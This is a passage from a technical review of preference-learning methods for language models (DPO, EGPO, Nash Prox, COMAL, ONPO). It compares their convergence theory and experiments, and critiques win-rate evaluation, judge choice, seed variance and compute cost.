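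The difference comes from the sigmoid. Near the optimum, the gradient for a pair is proportional to its error times $\sigma'(x)$, where $x$ is the true reward difference. This slope is largest for close pairs, so uniform sampling corrects lopsided pairs more slowly. Sampling each pair in proportion to

$$\frac{1}{\sigma'(x)}=2+e^{x}+e^{-x}$$

evens out the speeds, and a single step can then cancel all the error except a remainder proportional to its square. A trainer can do this by mixing uniform pairs with pairs that contain one response favoured by the rewards and one disfavoured by them. The true rewards are unknown, so Shi and colleagues use the rewards that the current policy implies.

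In a test with a 7-billion-parameter model on safety-related prompts, an adapted version of this sampler beat the starting model 80.7% of the time after three rounds, compared with 78.3% for ordinary on-policy sampling and 73.3% for standard DPO. The same reward model labelled the training pairs and scored the results, so the test does not show whether people would agree. Shi and colleagues leave the convergence theory for log-linear policies to future work. They note that if the true rewards are linear in the same features as the policy's logits, comparing a small set of responses that covers all the features is enough to find the optimum.

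When the policy cannot express the rewards, the sampler changes what training converges to. In the one-parameter example with $\beta=1$, uniform sampling leads to $\theta=-0.43$. Drawing both responses from the current policy leads to about −0.87 and a mean reward of 1.36, close to the best possible 1.42. As $y_2$ becomes more likely, more of the comparisons involve it and fewer compare $y_1$ with $y_3$.

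DPO may also leave the policy unchanged, as it does with a uniform policy in a log-linear example from *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* (2025). Gopalan and colleagues object that this example relies on a degenerate, symmetric reward function, but the one-parameter policy also stays at $\theta=0$ with their less symmetric rewards when the ratio of the counts is 3.65. The loss is then already at its minimum, so a faster optimiser would not change the policy either.

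RLHF is not better in general, because its reward model may be limited too. Suppose the reward model in the example can express only rewards of the form $(t,-t,0)$. With the skewed counts and $\beta=1$, it learns $t=0.40$, and the best policy for those rewards is at $\theta=0.40$, which is also where DPO converges. Online DPO with on-policy samples would do better than both. *Understanding the Performance Gap in Preference Learning* also shows that online DPO can outperform RLHF and standard DPO when the reward model and the policy have equivalent limitations.

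## What experiments with neural policies and language models show

Few of the convergence theorems cover neural networks, and the guarantees in those few take effect too late to be useful for a language model. The case for two-step and proximal methods therefore depends on experiments. Researchers can compute exactly how exploitable a policy is in a small game, but with language models they have to rely on win rates, which are much harder to interpret.

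### Small networks in games with a computable equilibrium

Tiapkin and colleagues trained a three-layer network on a game with 100 responses. Each prompt is a random 2-by-2 matrix $\Theta$, and the preference probabilities are

$$P_{ij} = \sigma(M_{ij} - M_{ji}), \qquad M = U\Theta V^{\top},$$

where $U$ and $V$ are fixed random matrices with one row per response. No Bradley-Terry model fits these preferences. Each training step draws 128 new prompts, so the network sees 1.28 million different games in 10,000 steps and has to generalise between them. The reference policy is uniform and the KL weight is 0.01.

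Tiapkin and colleagues averaged the results over 25 random seeds. Online DPO diverged, and Nash Prox ended up less exploitable than all the other methods. The exploitability of Online IPO, Nash-MD and EGPO sometimes rose again during training. They conclude that EGPO's two-step update is not enough to stabilise training with function approximation.

That conclusion is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate the cause. EGPO's look-ahead did help in a separate test with a tabular policy and a single cycle of three responses, each of which always beats the next. With the same number of gradient evaluations, both EGPO and Nash Prox moved more steadily than online IPO, with EGPO doing better early on and Nash Prox later. The larger game replaces the table with a network, but it also adds many prompts and uses the Adam optimiser. Adam carries over momentum from earlier steps, which EGPO's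 theory doesn't account for, so Adam may partly explain EGPO's poor result.

Tiapkin and colleagues were also testing their own method, Nash Prox, against its rivals. They searched over the same five learning rates for every baseline, which is reasonably fair, but Nash Prox has an additional schedule for its slowly moving target. This probably matters little, since the schedule did about as well as the best fixed rate and was less sensitive to its setting. They also found that moving the target a little at every step worked better than copying the weights every 10, 100 or 1,000 steps, although copying is closer to what the convergence theorem describes.

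Zhou and colleagues ran neural simulations for EGPO. Their game has one prompt and 100 responses, and the network has hidden layers of ten units and takes random noise as input. They plot duality gaps both for exact gradients and for gradients estimated from 100 samples, but the conclusions they draw from their simulations concern only tabular policies with exact gradients. Comparing their tabular and neural runs would not isolate the effect of the network, because the number of responses and the step size also differ. At a KL weight of 0.01, the tabular runs use ten responses and a step size of 0.02, while the neural runs use 100 responses and a step size of 0.003.

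Outside preference training, Wang and colleagues also report that standard deep reinforcement learning methods had poor last-iterate convergence in Kuhn poker, a three-card game. Oscillation is therefore a problem for small networks in games with strong cycles. Whether language models have the same problem depends on the preferences they train on.

### EGPO on safety prompts

Zhou and colleagues trained Gemma-2-2B for ten epochs on prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, a dataset of safety-related questions, with responses of up to 64 tokens. A second Gemma-2-2B, fine-tuned on public preference data, served as the preference model in training and as the judge afterwards. They scored each checkpoint by its win rate against the reference policy, in per cent:

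| Epoch | EGPO | Mirror descent | Nash-MD | MPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 62.5 | 55.5 | 56.7 | 57.7 |
| 3 | 74.4 | 66.7 | 65.3 | 57.2 |
| 5 | 76.9 | 70.1 | 69.8 | 58.0 |
| 7 | 75.7 | 70.2 | 72.1 | 71.9 |
| 10 | 75.2 | 70.7 | 72.9 | 66.3 |

EGPO peaked at 77.4% after eight epochs, while Nash-MD reached 72.9% and mirror descent 72.8%. In direct comparisons between the two best checkpoints of each method, EGPO won 53% to 56% of the time against Nash-MD, 56% to 58% against mirror descent, and 51% to 53% against MPO.

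The comparison with mirror descent is the best controlled, because the two methods used the same KL weight, learning rate and sampling settings. MPO sampled its responses differently. Its win rate stayed below 59% for six epochs, then jumped by 13 points and declined again. The jump would make sense if MPO replaced its reference policy around the seventh epoch, since a fixed reference limits how far the policy can move.

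EGPO's advantage over mirror descent seems to have a simpler explanation than damping oscillation, which is that its updates moved the model further in practice. With small steps, the trial policy is almost the same as the current one, so the two methods should follow nearly the same path at first and separate only as rotation builds up. But EGPO was seven points ahead after one epoch and less than five points ahead after ten. Mirror descent's win rate rose for six epochs and then stayed between 70% and 72%, which is not obviously a cycle.

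### Nash Prox with a separate judge

Tiapkin and colleagues trained Gemma-3-4B with low-rank adapters for one pass over about 80,000 prompts. A 2-billion-parameter model supplied the preferences in training, and a different model with 27 billion parameters judged the final answers. Nash Prox won 56.3% of comparisons against online IPO and 53.4% against online DPO, with 99.9% confidence intervals of ±1.7 percentage points. All three methods beat the supervised fine-tuned model in about 94% of comparisons.

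Tiapkin and colleagues showed the judge each pair of answers in both orders and discarded the roughly 40% of comparisons in which the order changed the judge's choice. Discarding them is reasonable, but it makes the differences look larger. Counting them as ties would put Nash Prox's win rates at about 53.8% and 52.1%.

Online DPO beat online IPO 52.8% of the time, even though it had diverged in the small game. The small game therefore did not predict the ranking of these two methods. The divergence may not have appeared here because the cycles in the language model's preferences were too weak, or because the run of about 2,500 updates was too short.

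The comparison with online IPO gives some indirect evidence that Nash Prox is more stable. Tiapkin and colleagues tuned each method separately, and the best KL weight toward the fixed reference was 0.001 for Nash Prox and 0.01 for online IPO, which did worse with 0.001. Nash Prox's second anchor, which had a weight of 0.01, may have allowed it to use a weaker pull toward the fixed reference. Another possible explanation is that Nash Prox had a third setting to tune, which gave it three times as many combinations to choose from. The same judge selected the best settings and produced the final scores.

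### COMAL over dozens of iterations

Most experiments with iterative training stop after about three rounds, too soon to reveal a slow cycle. In an early version of COMAL, Liu and colleagues trained Qwen2-1.5B for up to 42 iterations, or seven passes over the UltraFeedback prompts. An 8-billion-parameter preference model chose the best and worst of five responses to each prompt and also judged the results.

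Iterative IPO improved fastest at first, but after the first pass it fell behind and its outputs grew rapidly longer. INPO's win rates declined after five passes with both weak and strong regularisation. COMAL followed the weakly regularised INPO run for two passes, then refreshed the reference policy and kept improving until the sixth pass.

The best checkpoints of each method differed little in direct comparisons. COMAL won 55.9% of comparisons against iterative IPO, 55.2% against strongly regularised INPO and 51.3% against weakly regularised INPO. With 805 test prompts, a win rate near one half has a standard error of about 1.8 percentage points, so the 51.3% result is indistinguishable from a tie. COMAL's more convincing advantage is that it could train for longer before its performance declined.

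The 2026 version used larger models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B, for 18 iterations. With a step size of 500, iterative IPO and INPO both deteriorated rapidly at the seventh iteration on Llama. Reducing the step size to about 10 kept them stable but limited how much they improved. COMAL's final Llama policy won 60.2% of comparisons against the best iterative IPO checkpoint and 64.2% against the best INPO checkpoint.

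Besides refreshing its reference, COMAL cut its step size from 500 to 10 after six iterations on Llama, just before the other methods broke down. The published comparison includes runs that used the small step size from the start, but none that made the same cut without refreshing the reference, so the smaller steps may account for much of the stability. The early version has the same weakness, because it reduced the step size from 500 to 100 when it refreshed the reference.

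The Qwen2.5-7B experiment avoids this problem because every method kept a step size of 500 and trained stably. COMAL won 56.9% of comparisons against iterative IPO and 57.9% against INPO. These results are better evidence that refreshing the reference improves performance, but they do not show that it prevents training failures.

### Preferences that could not cycle

The 2026 experiments also could not test whether COMAL handles cyclic preferences for a given prompt. To imitate disagreement between people, Liu and colleagues averaged the preference probabilities of two Bradley-Terry reward models. Let $d_1$ and $d_2$ be the differences between the scores that the two models give to responses A and B. Then A beats B with probability

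$$\tfrac12\big[\sigma(d_1)+\sigma(d_2)\big].$$

Since $\sigma(d_2) = 1-\sigma(-d_2)$, this exceeds one half exactly when $\sigma(d_1) > \sigma(-d_2)$, or equivalently when $d_1+d_2>0$. So the majority prefers the response with the higher total score. A single Bradley-Terry model may not reproduce the exact probabilities, but the majorities cannot form a cycle. If there are no ties, the Nash policy always gives the response with the highest total score.

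The breakdown on Llama therefore needs another explanation. Large steps and inaccurate inner training seem more likely causes than a cycle between overall styles of answering, because smaller steps prevented the breakdown. Such a cycle could in principle occur if a network cannot adjust its answers to each prompt separately, since pooling prompts can create one. Liu and colleagues suggest that Llama-3-8B-Instruct had already had so much post-training that further updates were delicate.

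The two reward models that labelled the training pairs also scored the results, so the policies got worse on the measure that training was meant to improve. The breakdown is therefore also not a case of a policy exploiting a flawed reward model. The policies may have overfitted the training prompts, since the test prompts came from a different dataset.

When GPT-4 judged the models on two standard benchmarks, COMAL's advantage over iterative IPO mostly disappeared:

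| Model and benchmark | Iterative IPO | INPO | COMAL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, AlpacaEval | 50.6% | 51.6% | 53.5% |
| Llama, Arena-Hard | 43.8% | 41.0% | 41.3% |
| Qwen, AlpacaEval | 42.9% | 39.8% | 42.2% |
| Qwen, Arena-Hard | 64.5% | 62.2% | 63.0% |

Iterative IPO has no last-iterate guarantee, yet it did better than COMAL in three of the four tests. Liu and colleagues point out that they compared iterative IPO's best checkpoint with COMAL's last one, and that Arena-Hard measures performance against one fixed opponent, which COMAL does not optimise for. COMAL was also better at preserving other abilities. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Llama model scored 77.0% before training, 77.5% after COMAL and 71.5% after iterative IPO.

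### Optimistic updates

Zhang and colleagues trained ONPO with a pairwise preference model and used GPT-4 to judge the answers, so the gains do not come only from fitting the training judge better. ONPO beat INPO on AlpacaEval 2 and improved the Mistral model's Arena-Hard score from 25.3% to 29.7%. On MT-Bench, it scored 7.68 with Mistral and 8.40 with Llama, compared with 7.46 and 8.28 for INPO. With Mistral, it also beat the baselines on both AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard at every step size they tried, over a threefold range.

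Zhang and colleagues say these results agree with their faster bound on the duality gap, but the gains could also come from dropping INPO's KL penalty. They found no loss of general abilities, with ONPO averaging 55.4% over six academic tests, compared with 54.6% for the Mistral model before training and 54.4% for INPO.

Wu and colleagues tested OMPO on multi-turn conversations and mathematical reasoning, and report that it was effective on both.

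### Win rates and exploitability

A policy's win rate against any one opponent gives a lower bound on its duality gap. For example, EGPO's fifth checkpoint beat Nash-MD's eighth 56.0% of the time, so the Nash-MD policy has a duality gap of at least 0.12. EGPO beat all its opponents in the published comparison, so those results give no useful bound on its own gap, and a policy that nobody trained might still beat it easily.

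These win rates also leave out the KL penalty. EGPO and Nash-MD aim for the equilibrium of the regularised game, and a policy that moves further from its reference may win more often but be further from that equilibrium. Comparing two methods on their own objective would require their KL divergences as well as their win rates.

A win rate against the starting model can be particularly misleading. In the 2026 Llama experiments, COMAL beat the starting model 90.4% of the time. DPO, IPO, INPO and iterative IPO all beat the starting model more often, but COMAL beat each of them in direct comparisons. Benchmarks with a fixed opponent have the same limitation. ONPO's Llama model scored higher than Claude 3 Opus on AlpacaEval 2 (48.6% against 40.5%) but much lower on Arena-Hard (36.4% against 60.4%).

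Zhou and colleagues noticed a similar discrepancy. MPO did slightly worse than Nash-MD against the reference policy but won their direct comparisons. They describe this as non-transitive behaviour, but MPO beats Nash-MD and both beat the reference, so there is no cycle. In their comparison of the best checkpoints, every majority fits a single ranking, which from best to worst is EGPO, MPO, Nash-MD, mirror descent, online IPO, a policy-gradient version of Nash-MD, and the reference policy. The Bradley-Terry model predicts that MPO would win 49% of its comparisons with Nash-MD, and MPO won 51% to 54%. The discrepancy is real but small, and it doesn't suggest that a policy could improve by cycling.

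Playing a method's own checkpoints against one another would test for cycling more directly. In a cycle, each checkpoint usually beats its recent predecessors but loses to some older ones, whereas a checkpoint from a model that is only getting worse loses to its recent predecessors too. Zhou and colleagues did not compare checkpoints of the same method, and Liu and colleagues scored checkpoints against a fixed group of opponents, which separates the two cases less clearly.

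To estimate exploitability, researchers could freeze the final policy and train a new model to beat it. The new model's win rate would still give only a lower bound on the gap, but a much stronger one than a few ready-made opponents provide. If models trained this way won less often against policies from EGPO or COMAL than against those from mirror descent, that would support the claim that EGPO and COMAL bring a language model closer to equilibrium.

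### Judges, seeds and diversity

The choice of judge determines which question an experiment can answer:

| Method | Model trained | Preference model in training | Judge of the results |
|---|---|---|---|
| EGPO | Gemma-2-2B | A second Gemma-2-2B | The same model |
| COMAL, early version | Qwen2-1.5B | Llama-3-OffsetBias-8B | The same model |
| COMAL, 2026 version | Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B | Average of two reward models | The same average, and GPT-4 on two benchmarks |
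| Nash Prox | Gemma-3-4B | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-3-27B |
| ONPO | Mistral-7B, Llama-3-8B | An 8B preference model | GPT-4 |

Using the same judge for training and evaluation is the right choice for testing an optimiser, because it measures progress on the training objective. It doesn't show that people would prefer the answers. A different judge is more informative about quality, but a better score may then arise because the two judges happen to score answers similarly, rather than because optimisation improved.

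*An Empirical Study on Preference Tuning Generalization and Diversity Under Domain Shift* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compared an AI judge, GPT-5-nano, with human annotators. On question-answering tasks, the judge agreed with the annotators 62% to 80% of the time, while the annotators agreed with one another 69% to 77% of the time. Random errors of this size would make differences between methods look smaller than they are. If a judge chose wrongly in 30% of comparisons regardless of the method, a true win rate of 58.5% would appear as 53.4%. A systematic bias, for example toward longer answers, could produce a 53.4% win rate between equally good models.

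A model can also have a high win rate even though its answers have collapsed into a narrow range. Karouzos and colleagues used synthetic preference data in which a larger model's answers always counted as better. Llama-3.1-8B reached its best win rate on news summaries, 83%, with supervised fine-tuning alone on the larger model's answers. But they found that training on such synthetic data made the models' answers much less varied. They did not test any of the two-step or proximal methods. Still, collapse is one of the failures these methods are supposed to prevent, so the result shows that a high win rate is not enough to rule out instability.

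Uncertainty about the training runs themselves is a larger problem. Tiapkin and colleagues report variation over 25 seeds in their small game and confidence intervals for their language-model results. The published win rates for EGPO, COMAL and ONPO have no error bars. EGPO's evaluation used ten responses to each of 100 prompts. The standard error of a win rate would be at most 1.6 points if the ten results for each prompt were independent, but could be as high as 5 points if they were always the same. EGPO's lead of one to three points over MPO could therefore be due to the choice of prompts.

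The intervals for Nash Prox account only for variation in the judging. Their width implies about 13,000 consistent judgements, roughly three for each of the 4,220 validation prompts, so several judgements probably came from the same prompt, but the formula treats them all as independent. The intervals also leave out the variation that would appear if Tiapkin and colleagues retrained each model with a different seed. That variation could be large in unstable training, where a small early difference may determine whether a run breaks down.

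### Costs

Repeating the long runs takes a lot of compute. In the 2026 COMAL experiments, each run of an iterative method took about 100 hours on eight GPUs, or about 800 GPU-hours. Five seeds for each of three methods would take about 12,000 GPU-hours. The earlier experiments with Qwen2-1.5B took about five hours per iteration on eight GPUs, so 42 iterations took almost 1,700 GPU-hours.

Liu and colleagues report that the compute COMAL needs per iteration is within a few per cent of that of the other methods they tested. Nash Prox needs memory for its target model, but training computes no gradients through that model, and with low-rank adapters the extra memory is negligible. A full Nash Prox run took about 11 hours on three GPUs, one of which ran the preference model, for a total of 33 GPU-hours.

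EGPO uses more computing resources because each update needs two gradient evaluations, and the trainer must return to the original weights before applying the second gradient. Adam stores two running averages for every trainable weight, so the trainer may have to save and restore these as well. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that EGPO effectively uses two iterations per update, and leave reducing this overhead to future work.

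After five epochs, EGPO had a 76.9% win rate against the reference, compared with 70.7% for mirror descent and 72.9% for Nash-MD after ten epochs. EGPO would therefore still be ahead at equal compute even if its extra gradient doubled the compute per epoch.

Implementation can affect compute much more than the number of gradients does. Tiapkin and colleagues left EGPO and Nash-MD out of their language-model comparison because they estimated that each would take about 1,000 GPU-hours per configuration, some 30 times as many as Nash Prox. They attribute EGPO's estimate to the published code, which repeatedly moves the optimiser's state out of memory and loads it back. For Nash-MD, the bottleneck is sampling from the geometric mixture of two policies. A more efficient implementation of EGPO might bring its compute closer to twice that of a one-step method. Because they left EGPO out, no experiment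 has yet compared it with Nash Prox on a language model, and the evidence that its two steps are insufficient with function approximation comes from the small game.
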